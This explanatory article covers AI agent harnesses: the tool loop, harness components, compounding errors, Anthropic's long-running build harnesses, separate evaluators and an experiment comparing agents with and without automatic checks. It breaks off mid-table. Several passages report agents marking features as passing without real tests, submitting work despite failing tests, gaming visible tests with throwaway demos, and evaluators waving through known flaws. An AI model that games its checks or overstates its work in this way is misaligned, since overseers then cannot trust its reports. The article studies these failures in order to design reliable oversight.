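# Agent harnesses and the reliability of AI decisions

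## What an agent harness is and how its loop works

An agent harness is the software around a language model that lets the model work through a task in a loop. The harness gives the model the current situation, carries out the action the model chooses, returns the result and controls when the loop ends. Together, the model and harness make up an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two widely used harnesses for programming, and firms build others to issue refunds, answer customers or check invoices. Some writers call a harness a "scaffold".

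A firm that leaves decisions to an agent depends on both the model and the harness. The model evaluates the case, while the harness determines which facts the model receives, which actions it can take and whether anything checks its decision before money is transferred. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes to an agent's success.

### What a model cannot do alone

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can write "I have opened the file" but cannot open one itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of its documentation for developers who build on Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." Instead, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and supplies its arguments. The harness reads the request, runs the operation and sends back the output. The model receives the developer's description of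 the tool and the result of the call, but never the code behind the tool.

A model also retains nothing from one call to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the programming interface to Claude is stateless by default, so the developer's software sends the whole conversation with every request. The developer can also write the earlier replies in that conversation instead of using Claude's own. The model's only record of what it has done is therefore the history the harness sends. Anthropic is testing a feature that keeps a conversation on its own servers, but the conversation expires five minutes after its last request. OpenAI offers a comparable option, but according to Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Codex does not use it, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to serve customers who do not want OpenAI to retain their data.

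Because the harness resends the full history with each model call, an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account in one call. Codex handles this with compaction, which replaces the full history with a shorter list of items that represents it once the conversation passes a set length. In its guide to the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the loop inside Claude Code, Anthropic warns that compaction may drop specific instructions from early in a session. It advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the harness reinserts with every request.

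### A travel expense claim, step by step

Suppose a firm uses an agent to decide travel expenses. An employee claims €430 for two hotel nights at €190 each and a €50 taxi ride. The firm's policy caps hotels at €180 a night unless a manager approved a higher rate in advance. The harness gives the model tools to read receipts, search the policy, look up approvals, pay a claim and refer a claim to a person. In each step, or pass through the loop, the harness calls the model, the model proposes an action, and the harness handles the action and returns the result to the model.

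| Step | What the model sees | What it proposes | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its instructions, the list of tools and the claim form | Read the receipts | Fetches the receipts and adds their text to the conversation |
| 2 | The same, plus the receipts | Search the policy for hotel limits | Runs the search and adds the €180 rule |
| 3 | The same, plus the rule | Look up an advance approval | Queries the approvals database and adds "none found" |
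| 4 | The same, plus the empty result | Pay €430 | Compares the amount with the limit, blocks the payment and returns the reason |
| 5 | The same, plus the rejection | Pay €410 | Pays €410, enters the payment in the action log and adds the confirmation |
| 6 | The same, plus the confirmation | No tool call, only a message that explains the €20 deduction | Delivers the message and ends the loop |

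The cycle has four phases: perceive, plan, act and evaluate. The harness does most of the perceiving, because it assembles everything in the second column. The model plans by reading that text and picking the next move, which the harness then carries out. Either can evaluate. In step 4, a few lines of ordinary code compare a sum with a limit, while in step 5 the model reads the rejection and corrects itself.

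By step 4 the model had every fact it needed and still proposed the wrong amount. The firm lost nothing, because a proposal is only text until the harness executes it. In Anthropic's kit, too, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result when a call is blocked, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot go on. Without the check, the €430 would have left the account, and the model would have based its closing message on a real payment confirmation.

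The loop normally ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. According to Anthropic, it can also end when the reply reaches its maximum length, or when the model produces a preset stop sequence or refuses the request. The loop can therefore end before the agent has decided the expense claim. The model may also keep requesting tools indefinitely, so harnesses limit the number of passes, the time or the money spent. A cap of three passes would have stopped the expense agent after its look-ups, before it made a decision. Spending can exceed its cap, because in Anthropic's kit the cost of a response is known only when the response arrives.

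What the agent reports at the end may not match what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the expense claim example, the agent could have written the same message in step 6 even if the payment had failed, so the evidence is the payment ledger and the action log, which records the tool calls the harness executed and their results.

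### The parts of a harness

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as a running program with six interfaces: observe, context, control, act, update and govern.

Observe converts raw signals into a form the model can use, for example by turning a scanned receipt into text. If the conversion reads €190 as €100, every later step uses the wrong figure. Context selects and arranges the instructions, history, tool descriptions and stored notes that go into the next call to the model. In the expense case, it kept the €180 rule in the model's input from step 3 onwards. Control coordinates the calls, including retries, recovery from errors, delegation to other agents, requests for human input and stopping. Act turns a proposal into an operation on a real system, in this case a transfer in the payment software.

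The update stage saves what later steps will need, such as summaries, files and the harness's own bookkeeping. The govern stage enforces permissions and budgets, validates and verifies the work, and hands over the result. This stage blocked the €430. It also includes the evaluator, the part of a harness that judges the agent's work before it is accepted, which may be a program or another call to a model.

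Zhang and colleagues also write the loop in symbols. The environment emits a raw signal x. The harness forms an observation, o = Observe(x, μ), where μ is its memory. It then builds the context, c = Context(g, o, μ), from the goal g, the observations so far and the memory. The model samples a proposal y from a probability distribution that depends on c. The control and govern steps process y before any action a reaches the environment, which then changes state and emits a new signal. One proposal may lead to no action or to several. Because the model samples y, the same context can produce a different proposal the next time, so a single successful run is weak evidence of an agent's reliability.

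This definition excludes the environment, which here includes the approvals database and the ledger, and the criteria for success, which are up to the firm. A harness can enforce a €180 limit because somebody wrote the limit down, but none of the six interfaces can settle whether to reimburse an employee who took the last room in town after a cancelled flight.

In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) identify almost the same six parts under other names. They add that the parts do not correspond one to one to the things an agent does. Perception, for instance, depends both on how the harness converts a signal and on whether it includes the result in the context. An expense agent that overlooks a receipt may have a faulty scanner or a context builder that left out the page, and its final decision would look the same either way.

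The loop dates from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which had the model PaLM-540B alternate written thoughts with actions and observations. *ReAct* already reported that the model could get stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) held the model fixed and changed its interface. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of 300 programming tasks with commands designed for a language model, 11.0% with an ordinary command line and a worked demonstration, and 7.3% with the command line alone.

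### What counts as a harness

Products that can do very different things are all called agents, so it is useful to have a test for what counts as a harness. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) proposes four questions, all of which a system must pass.

1. Does it run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, in which what it observes can change the next step?
2. Does it let the model alter an external environment? Read-only access fails.
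3. Does it actively manage the context? The choice of what to keep must depend on the content of the task, so merely cutting the oldest text when space runs out fails.
4. Does it have at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates? A cap on tool calls passes. A line in a log fails, because it changes nothing about the execution.

Autocomplete in a code editor is not an agent harness because it suggests text without running a loop, changing the files itself or verifying anything. A fixed pipeline that always retrieves, generates and formats in that order is not one either. By the same reasoning, a program that reads every expense claim, extracts the total and drafts a letter is not a harness, however good its model is. De Macedo does consider a bare loop a rudimentary harness if it reruns a set of software tests after each step and reports success only when they pass.

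The third question is the hardest to apply. SWE-agent passes it in de Macedo's classification, and its search and file-viewing commands do select by content. But one of its rules for trimming history shortens every observation before the last five to a single line, based only on age, so the answer depends on which mechanism one examines. The fourth question matters most for reliability, because a model can fail to follow an instruction such as "never pay above the limit", while the comparison in step 4 of the expense claim holds whatever the model writes.

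An agent harness is also different from an evaluation harness, which Anthropic defines as the infrastructure that supplies instructions and tools, runs the tasks, records the steps, grades the outputs and adds up the scores. Both descend from the "test harness" of ordinary software engineering, and the shared name causes confusion. If the firm replayed 200 old expense claims to see how often its agent agreed with the accounts department, the software that replayed and scored them would be the evaluation harness. Its loop goes from one claim to the next, as de Macedo points out, while the agent harness runs its own loop within each claim. The resulting score applies to a model-harness pair, meaning one model running in one agent harness.

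### How errors accumulate, and what a check is worth

The expense claim took six steps. Reconciling a department's travel for a quarter might take fifty, and the chance of at least one error grows with each step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) set out the simplest model of this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and a single error spoils the task, a task of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. An agent that is right 98% of the time at each step would therefore complete a fifty-step task only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

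Now let the harness check every step. Call the error rate q, so that q = 0.02, and let the check catch a share d of the errors. When it catches one, the model tries that step once more, and the harness accepts the second attempt as it stands. An error can survive in two ways. The check may miss it, with probability q(1−d). Or the check catches it and the retry goes wrong as well, with probability q·d·q. The effective error per step is the sum:

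q(1−d) + q·d·q

With d = 0.9, this comes to 0.002 + 0.00036 = 0.00236, and all fifty steps succeed about 89% of the time. With d = 0.3, it comes to 0.014 + 0.00012 = 0.01412, and all fifty succeed about 49% of the time. The calculation assumes that steps are independent and equally likely to fail, that a retry is no more likely to fail than a first attempt, and that the check never raises a false alarm. The last two rows of the table each relax one of these assumptions.

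| Check on each step | Effective error per step | All 50 steps correct | Length at which success falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 36% | 35 steps |
| Catches 90% of errors | 0.24% | 89% | 294 steps |
| Catches 30% of errors | 1.4% | 49% | 49 steps |
| Catches 90%, but half of all retries fail | 1.1% | 58% | 63 steps |
| Catches 90%, but also rejects 10% of correct steps | 0.43% | 81% | 161 steps |

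The values of d are illustrative, but the gap between 90% and 30% reflects a real design choice. A check that draws on something outside the model, such as a ledger, a calculation or a software test, fails for different reasons than the model does. A check that asks the same model to review its own work tends to miss the same errors. If the model took the €180 limit to cover only the first night, it may well read the rule the same way on review. Florida Atlantic University's teaching page *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* counts a second model with a different prompt as an acceptable outside check, but warns that self-critique alone is weak. SWE-agent uses the stronger kind of check. When an edit introduces certain errors that a syntax checker can detect, the harness discards the edit and asks the model to try again. This check is still narrow, since code without syntax errors can do the wrong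 thing.

The assumption most open to doubt is that each step fails independently of the others. Sinha and colleagues tested it with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers then edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Larger models were no less prone to this effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning.

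Models that reason before they answer largely avoided this problem, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode carried out more than 2,100 steps of the same kind in one turn. This is a strong reason not to assume that current models have the weaker models' error rates. The problem remains in messier work, where a wrong early assumption can shape everything that follows. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step across long tasks fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and agents that had made an error rarely recovered.

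*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares the simple formula with results from ten models. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 33.0%, but the model completed 22.2%, which fits the idea that one mistake makes the next more likely. However, the ten models together averaged slightly more on very long tasks (52.1%) than on long ones (50.5%), and a constant risk per step would never produce a rise. The formula is better for comparing designs than for predicting how a given agent will perform. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, also reports that coding agents often show measurable warning signs before they fail, so the risk at a given step depends on what happened earlier.

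Dependence between errors is especially damaging to retries. The fourth row of the table has the same good check as the second, but half of all second attempts fail, and success over fifty steps drops from 89% to 58%. What the harness leaves in the context after a failure may therefore matter as much as the check. Yang and colleagues built SWE-agent to remove all past error messages except the first once the model produces a properly formed response. They did this to keep the context short, but Sinha's results suggest that showing the model fewer past mistakes could also help it avoid new ones.

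### Reliable, as opposed to usually right

An agent that decides 90% of expense claims correctly may still be unreliable, depending on which claims it gets wrong and whether it makes the same decision when the same claim is submitted again.

Two agents can both score 90% but differ in how consistently they get the same claim right. Suppose the first always mishandles claims in foreign currency, which make up a tenth of the total, and gets everything else right, while the second has a one-in-ten chance of error on any claim. If each agent processes every claim three times, the first is right all three times on 90% of claims and the second on about 73% (0.9³). Anthropic uses the same arithmetic to show that an agent with a 75% success rate per attempt will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. That figure applies when errors occur at random, as the second agent's do.

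The two agents need different remedies. The firm can send foreign-currency claims to a person and trust the first agent with the rest. With the second, two employees who submit identical claims may receive different answers, and nobody can tell in advance which decisions to review. Repeated attempts would help only the second agent, and only if the harness has some way to identify the right answer among them. A single average score doesn't show these differences. Princeton's tests of consistency, robustness and calibration directly measure whether an agent repeats its results, whether it withstands small changes in its inputs, and whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

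## Anthropic's harness for building applications over several hours

Building a complete web application can take an agent hours and fill several context windows, so the harness has to carry the work from one session to the next and decide when it is finished. Anthropic described one such harness in a November 2025 post and another in a March 2026 post. In both, it reported on its own models and Agent SDK and gave demonstrations rather than controlled trials. The posts are most useful as a record of the ways long runs fail, because the engineers added each part of the harness after seeing a particular failure.

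### The November 2025 version

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* first describes running Claude Opus 4.5 in a plain loop with compaction, given a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai", the company's chat site. The model often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half finished. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the application to work again. The summaries from compaction were not always clear enough to prevent this. Later in a project, the model would start a new session, see that some features existed, and declare the whole job done.

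Anthropic gave the first session a different task from all the others. The first session expands the request into a list of features, more than 200 for the chat clone. Each entry describes something a user can do, gives the steps for checking it and starts out marked as failing. The session also writes a progress file and a setup script that starts the application, and makes the first entry in Git, a system that stores successive versions of the code. The list is meant to prevent sessions from finishing early, since a session that finds 150 entries still marked as failing has clear evidence that the job isn't done.

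*How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, by two Anthropic staff (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), describes the routine that every later session follows. The model reads the progress file, runs the setup script and confirms that the application still works. It then picks exactly one failing feature, builds it, tests it, saves the code to Git and marks the feature as passing. If any features remain, the harness starts another session with an empty context. The one-feature limit keeps the model from attempting everything at once, and the opening check keeps it from building on something the previous session broke.

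The engineers also found that the model marked features as done without testing them properly. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the post, Claude would test small pieces of code or send a single request to the server and miss that the feature did not work for a user. Anthropic therefore told it to test through Puppeteer, a tool that operates a web browser, and reported a dramatic improvement. But Puppeteer did not show the model the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that relied on those alerts remained buggier than the rest.

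Most of these measures depend on the model's cooperation. The session that builds a feature also marks it as passing. The engineers used the prompt to tell the model that removing or editing tests is unacceptable, and they stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text. Neither measure would stop a session from changing "failing" to "passing" without running a test, so neither counts as a control by de Macedo's fourth question. Prabaker and Wilson describe a stricter measure, a Claude Code plugin that returns the model to the task whenever it tries to stop. The plugin does this until the model reaches a maximum number of passes or gives a completion signal, and the model still chooses when to give that signal.

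ZenML points out that Anthropic published no completion rates, bug counts or costs for this version. Anthropic also did not know whether the approach would carry over from web applications to other long tasks, such as financial modelling.

### The March 2026 version

The second post, *Harness design for long-running application development*, is by the Anthropic engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran and addresses two more failures. One is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work early as it approached what it treated as the end of its context window, a behaviour Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction was not enough to stop this, because it shortens the history but continues the same session. A context reset clears the window and starts a new session from a written handover. Resets use extra time and tokens, and the new session has only the information in the handover.

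The other failure is that models grade their own work too leniently. When Rajasekaran asked them to evaluate it, they tended to praise it confidently even when a person would have found it mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether a page looks generic.

He therefore tried a separate evaluator on web page design first. One model session, the generator, built a page. Another, the evaluator, opened it in a browser, scored it for design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a critique for the generator to act on. Rajasekaran calibrated the scores with worked examples to match his own taste. A run took 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours. Scores generally rose, but he regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The first version, built before any feedback from the evaluator, was already better than what the model produced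 with no prompting, so some of the gain came from telling the generator what good work looks like.

For complete applications he added a third role, giving the harness a planner, a generator and an evaluator. Each was a model session with its own instructions.

The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. Without it, the generator started building straight away and produced an application with fewer features. Rajasekaran told the planner to describe what the product should do and leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in those decisions would spread into everything built on them. The November design had the same risk. Wilson said that its first session could list hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

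The generator builds one feature at a time in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, it proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal. They exchange files until they agree on a contract that defines "done" for that sprint. One sprint's contract, for a game's level editor, had 27 criteria. The contract fixes a weakness of the November list, which let the builder decide alone what counted as finished.

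After the sprint, the evaluator uses the application through Playwright, another browser tool, and checks the interface, the server and the database. It grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each criterion has a minimum score, and if any score falls short, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of faults. The evaluator does not see the generator's reasoning. Prabaker said the team had tried sharing it and preferred not to, because the generator's mistaken confidence can carry over to the evaluator.

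Anthropic has since built a similar division into Claude Code. According to VentureBeat, a separate evaluator decides when the agent has reached a goal, and Anthropic advises users to specify a measurable end state, a way to prove it and anything that must not change along the way.

### One game maker, built twice

Rajasekaran compared the harness with a single agent by giving both the same one-sentence request for a program that lets people design and play retro video games. Both used Opus 4.5.

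| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Scope | Editors and a play mode | 16 features over ten sprints |
| Playing the game | Characters appear but do not respond to the controls | The player can move and play, with faults |

The single agent's program looked plausible until Rajasekaran tried to play a game. The code that should have connected the characters to the running game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where. In the harness's version he could move and play, although his character sank into a platform and he got stuck behind a wall too high to jump over.

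The evaluator's log shows that it was useful for finding bugs. It found that the rectangle fill tool placed tiles only at the start and end of a drag. It also found that the delete key failed because the code required two values to be set, but clicking an object set only one. In a third case, the server mistook the word "reorder" in a web address for the number of an animation frame and returned an error. Prabaker said a bug like this last one had passed the unit tests, which check pieces of code separately.

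Anthropic compared the harness with a single agent on one request, ran each once, and had the harness's designer judge the results. The harness cost 22 times as much, and Anthropic did not report what a single agent would have achieved with $200, whether by working longer or by making many attempts. The planner also enlarged the task, so the two runs were building different products. The comparison supports the conclusion that testing a game by playing it can reveal that it does not work. It does not show how often the harness would succeed, or how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

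### Why a separate evaluator can help

Earlier research gives reason to distrust a model's review of its own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that models often did worse when asked to reconsider their answers without outside information about whether they were right. GPT-4's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review. Accuracy rose when the researchers used the correct answers to decide whether the model should try again. The models could use a reliable signal that an answer was wrong, but they could not produce one by rereading their work.

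The second reason is that models tend to score their own text above other text that people consider equally good, as *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found. Training a model to recognise its own writing strengthened the preference. A second session of the same model has the same preference, so a bank cannot treat a model as an independent reviewer of decisions made by another copy of it.

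Both studies used models that are now old. Models that reason at length before answering correct some mistakes as they go, which is probably why they resisted the accumulating errors in Sinha's experiment. Anthropic also advertised Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, as better at catching its own mistakes in code. The tendency to judge work leniently has lasted longer. In early runs of the March harness, Rajasekaran watched the evaluator identify real problems, decide they were not serious and approve the work anyway. The evaluator also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs.

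He improved the evaluator by reading its logs, finding judgments he disagreed with and rewriting its instructions. He needed several rounds before its grading seemed reasonable. Anthropic's main argument for separating the evaluator from the builder is that making a separate evaluator sceptical is far easier than making a builder critical of its own work, although the evaluator still tends to grade text written by a language model generously. The harness depends on a person who knows what good work looks like and has time to compare the evaluator's verdicts with their own.

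The March evaluator differs from self-review in having a fresh context, sceptical instructions, a written standard and a browser. Huang's result suggests that contact with the running application matters a great deal. A browser was not enough, though. The November harness had already given the builder one, and Rajasekaran says that applications from earlier harnesses often looked impressive but had real bugs when someone used them. Anthropic did not test the four differences separately.

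### Planning and checking, measured separately

In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) report a more controlled experiment in which they added parts to a harness one at a time. Their agents handled simulated customer-service requests for a shop, such as returns and order changes. A hidden program checked whether each outcome was correct.

To separate the value of planning from the effect of extra text, they gave agents either a handwritten plan for the task or the same number of words from the shop's policy, shuffled at random. Over 265 matched pairs of runs, the plans raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4. The gain was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 on the simpler ones. It also varied by model, from about 13 points for DeepSeek Flash and Qwen to slightly below zero for Kimi. If either DeepSeek Flash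 or Qwen is excluded, the interval for the overall gain includes zero.

This only partly supports Anthropic's planner, because people wrote these plans. When the models wrote their own, Qwen gained 17 points over the shuffled text, but the other three models in the main analysis tended to do worse than with the handwritten plans. The researchers also did not record what the plans' author knew about the correct solutions.

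For the checking half, a second call to the same model read the end of the conversation after the agent had finished and either accepted or rejected the result. This reviewer had much less information than Anthropic's evaluator. It saw at most eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and had no access to the shop's database. It still rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%), along with 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). The table gives pooled results from the experiment that compared all the parts on sixteen tasks with six models.

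| Added to the basic harness | Correct outcome | Wrong outcome accepted | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.9% | 58.3% | $0.014 |
| Handwritten plan | 48.1% | 50.2% | $0.014 |
| Evaluation with repair | 36.2% | 57.0% | $0.027 |
| Final check | 40.2% | 21.0% | $0.016 |
| Plan, repair, final check and other parts together | 35.9% | 18.3% | $0.074 |

Planning mainly affected how often the agent got the task right, and the final check affected which results the harness accepted. The row with the final check shows slightly more correct outcomes, but the check cannot have caused this because it ran after the hidden program had scored the task. The number of runs also differs between rows, so small differences in their results mean little.

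In the row for evaluation with repair, the repair loop doubled the cost and produced no visible gain. This is some evidence against Anthropic's design, which relies on the generator fixing what the evaluator finds. The two setups differ, because Anthropic's evaluator operates the finished application and works to an agreed contract, but the result is still a reason to measure whether a repair loop helps before adopting one.

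Which part is worth more depends on what a mistake costs. Zhang, Xu and Chen express the value of an added part as

net value = V·ΔP + L·ΔF − ΔC

where V is the value of a correct outcome, L the loss from accepting a wrong one, ΔP the gain in the success rate, ΔF the fall in the rate of wrong acceptances and ΔC the added cost. On tasks that change the shop's records, the final check reduced wrong acceptances by 48.4 points for less than one cent per run. If each one costs $200, the check is worth about $97 per run (200 × 0.484), against $35 for the plans. If each costs $2, the check is worth about $0.96 and the plans $1.97.

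The formula assigns no cost to correct results that the check withholds, although somebody has to deal with them. In a smaller trial on airline bookings, the check withheld 7 of 17 correct results. The check also runs too late to prevent some losses, because a refund has already been paid when the reviewer rejects the result. To prevent wrong payments, a firm needs to run its check before the payment, as in the expense claim.

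A 61% catch rate also doesn't make the remaining results safe. The shop's harness accepted 48 wrong results and at most 76 correct ones after the check, so more than a third of the accepted results were wrong. The agents had been wrong more often than right before the check, and a better agent with the same check would leave a smaller share of errors.

### Parts that outlive their purpose

Every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and a new model can make that assumption false. The clearest case is context resets, which Sonnet 4.5 needed because it hurried as its context filled up. Opus 4.5 did not hurry when Anthropic ran it in the same harness, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight". They still used time and tokens and made each new session rely on a handover. Rajasekaran dropped them and ran the agents in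 one continuous session with compaction.

Anthropic's own accounts differ on when the hurrying occurred. In his talk, Prabaker attributed it to Opus 4.5 and said it disappeared with Opus 4.6. Given this discrepancy, a firm has good reason to test for the behaviour in its own runs before removing a safeguard based only on which model it uses.

Rajasekaran first tried to cut the harness back radically, but he could not match the original's results and could no longer tell which parts mattered. He then removed one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, the generator worked coherently for over two hours without dividing the job into sprints, so he removed the sprints next and moved the evaluator to the end of each long build. He kept the planner because the generator still built too little without it.

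He tried the reduced harness on a browser-based music production program. The run took 3 hours 50 minutes and cost $124.70, of which $0.46 went to the planner, $113.85 to three rounds of building and $10.39 to three rounds of evaluation. The evaluations were cheap, but the second and third rounds of building cost $42.77, about a third of the total. The evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. Because Claude cannot hear, the evaluator could confirm that the controls worked but could not judge the music, which the people who listened to it thought was poor.

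Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when a task is beyond what the current model can do reliably alone. Opus 4.6 could reliably do harder tasks alone than Opus 4.5 could. His evidence for which tasks still need an evaluator is thin, because the model, the harness and the task all changed between the game maker and the music program, and he reported no single-agent run of the music program. To find out whether a part of the harness still helps, a firm would have to run the new model on the same tasks with and without that part, several times each.

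Both versions of the harness use files to record the state of the work, because compaction summaries can drift over a long session. Anthropic's later service for hosting agents keeps the full log of events outside both the context window and the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one can resume from the last event, and the model can look up earlier events that a summary left out.

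## One API service built with and without automatic checks

Rajasekaran compared a single agent with his full harness, but ran each only once. *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison. Naresh Jain, who founded the API-testing company Specmatic, had agents build the same web service ten times with added automatic checks and ten times without. He did this with both a strong model and a cheaper one.

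### The task and the two conditions

The service helps a shop's customers find products. It receives requests over the web, validates them, calls the shop's order system and validates the replies. After a successful search for available products, it must also publish only the first product to Kafka, a system that carries messages between programs. Every attempt started from the same detailed brief, which described what the service should do and left the code to the agent.

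Much of the difficulty is in handling failures. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), in which an AI agent called Foma summarizes Jain's article, lists several of the rules. If a request to create something times out, the service must answer with code 202, which means "accepted but not finished", and a link for checking progress. If a search fails temporarily, it must answer with code 429 and a waiting time. If a system it depends on fails, it must answer with code 503.

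Jain describes his additions using two terms from Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026). Guides steer an agent before it acts. Sensors observe the result afterwards and give the agent feedback it can use to correct itself. In the expense claim, the policy text was a guide, and the check that rejected the €430 payment and returned the reason was a sensor. Böckeler argues that an agent keeps repeating the same mistakes if it has only sensors, and never finds out whether its rules worked if it has only guides.

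The checked agents received both guides and sensors. Their guides were a machine-readable contract and instructions for verifying the service against it. The contract specified the service's requests and messages in standard formats and gave worked examples of failures. The sensors were the tests the agents ran against that contract. These tests return the same result each time on the same code, unlike Anthropic's evaluator, a model making a judgment. The unchecked agents had only the brief and some basic instructions. They still worked in Codex, itself an agent harness, so "unchecked" means without Jain's additions.

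Each attempt ran in its own container, with no memory of earlier attempts. When the agent finished, a separate program ran 178 acceptance tests on the service. The agents never saw these tests. Jain accepted a service only if it started and passed all 178.

### The results for the two models

GPT-6 Sol, the stronger model, passed ten out of ten attempts in each condition. Without the checks, an average attempt used about 1.1 million tokens, took just under 7 minutes and cost $0.406. With them, it used 11.3 million tokens, took almost 20 minutes and cost $2.679. The checks therefore multiplied token use by about 10.5 and cost by 6.6, with no benefit in the acceptance tests. Jain had expected the checks to save tokens by preventing wasted work. In exploratory runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also completed the task unaided on the first try.

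GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper model, passed in three of ten runs without the checks and in all ten with them. A Luna run with the checks cost $0.273, a third less than a Sol run without them.

Jain has a commercial interest in such checks. His company's tool turns a specification into tests and a stand-in server, according to API Evangelist's directory entry *Specmatic*. The Sol result runs against that interest, and he put it first in his article.

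### What went wrong without the checks

Luna's seven rejected services passed 94.8% of the functional checks, according to Foma's summary, and each passed at least 144 of the 178. If Jain had reported the average share of tests passed, unchecked Luna would have scored roughly 96%, and readers could easily have missed that most of its services broke the contract.

The errors occurred mainly where the service meets other systems. Some services answered a timed-out creation request with 503 or 400 instead of 202. Code 400 means the caller's request was invalid, and a caller who receives 503 may try again and create a duplicate. Other services sent the right message to Kafka but attached an extra header that the contract did not allow. In another case, the program read its access key from ORDER_API_API_KEY, but the launch settings supplied ORDER_API_KEY.

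Luna could evidently write this service, since it did so three times unaided, but the checks made it succeed consistently. It is less clear which part of the checks was responsible. The contract included worked examples of failures, and the unchecked runs went wrong partly in failure handling, so reading the contract might have been enough to prevent some errors. An agent is more likely to find a wrong key name by running the program. Jain varied the guides and sensors together. A third group of agents, with the contract but no tests, would have separated their effects, much as Zhang, Xu and Chen separated planning from checking.

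### Why the builder should not write the deciding tests

An agent that writes both the code and its tests can put the same mistake into both. Suppose it misreads the brief as saying that a timed-out request should return 503. It writes code that returns 503 and a test that checks for 503, and the test passes. Böckeler found that most people who give coding agents a lot of freedom rely on tests the agent wrote, along with some manual testing, and considers this "not good enough yet".

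*agentic testing* (Luu, 2026) documents this problem in agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to implement Zstd, a data compression format, from its specification. Luu tried 26 instructions about testing, with 80 runs for each instruction at each level of reasoning effort, and checked each program with hidden tests. Zstd requires the program to reverse the order of some bits. Agents often forgot this and then tested their code on palindromic data, which is the same in either direction, so their tests passed.

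Asking agents for a second version did not produce an independent one either. Luu told some agents to use differential testing, which gives the same input to separately written programs and compares the outputs. In 135 of 160 runs, the agents did something of the kind, but they never wrote two complete programs. Where a comparison might have caught a bug, they wrote the same bug into both versions. Agents told to write their tests before the code produced twice as many tests but still did worse than agents given no instructions about testing.

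A working test does not help if the agent ignores its result. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared coding agents' own test runs with the verdicts of a separate grader. In at least 43 of 300 failures (14.3%), the agent submitted its work even though the last mention of a test in its own output showed that test failing, and the work later failed the same test in grading. Jain's acceptance tests avoid this problem because they reject a faulty service whatever the agent reports.

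*Building to the Test* (2026) gives a reason to hide the deciding tests from the builder, too. Agents with access to the tests passed them with a throwaway demonstration and left the software library they were supposed to build unused or missing. Agents without access built too little of the library, so hidden tests do not guarantee a complete product. They find only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Böckeler points out that no sensor can establish correctness if people never clearly specified what they wanted.

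Old claims that the accounts department has already decided could serve as acceptance tests for the expense agent, as long as the firm keeps them out of the agent's instructions and examples.

### Cost per accepted result

An attempt that fails still costs money, so the price of one attempt is a poor basis for comparing agents. A better measure is

cost per accepted result = cost per attempt ÷ pass rate

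If attempts are independent and the firm repeats them until one passes, it needs 1 ÷ (pass rate) attempts on average, or about 3.3 when three in ten pass. In his summary, Jain gives costs only for the checked Luna runs, so c in the table stands for the cost of an unchecked run.

| Model | Jain's checks | Accepted | Cost per attempt | Cost per accepted service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | No | 10 of 10 | $0.406 | $0.406 |
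| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | 10 of 10 | $2.679 | $2.679 |
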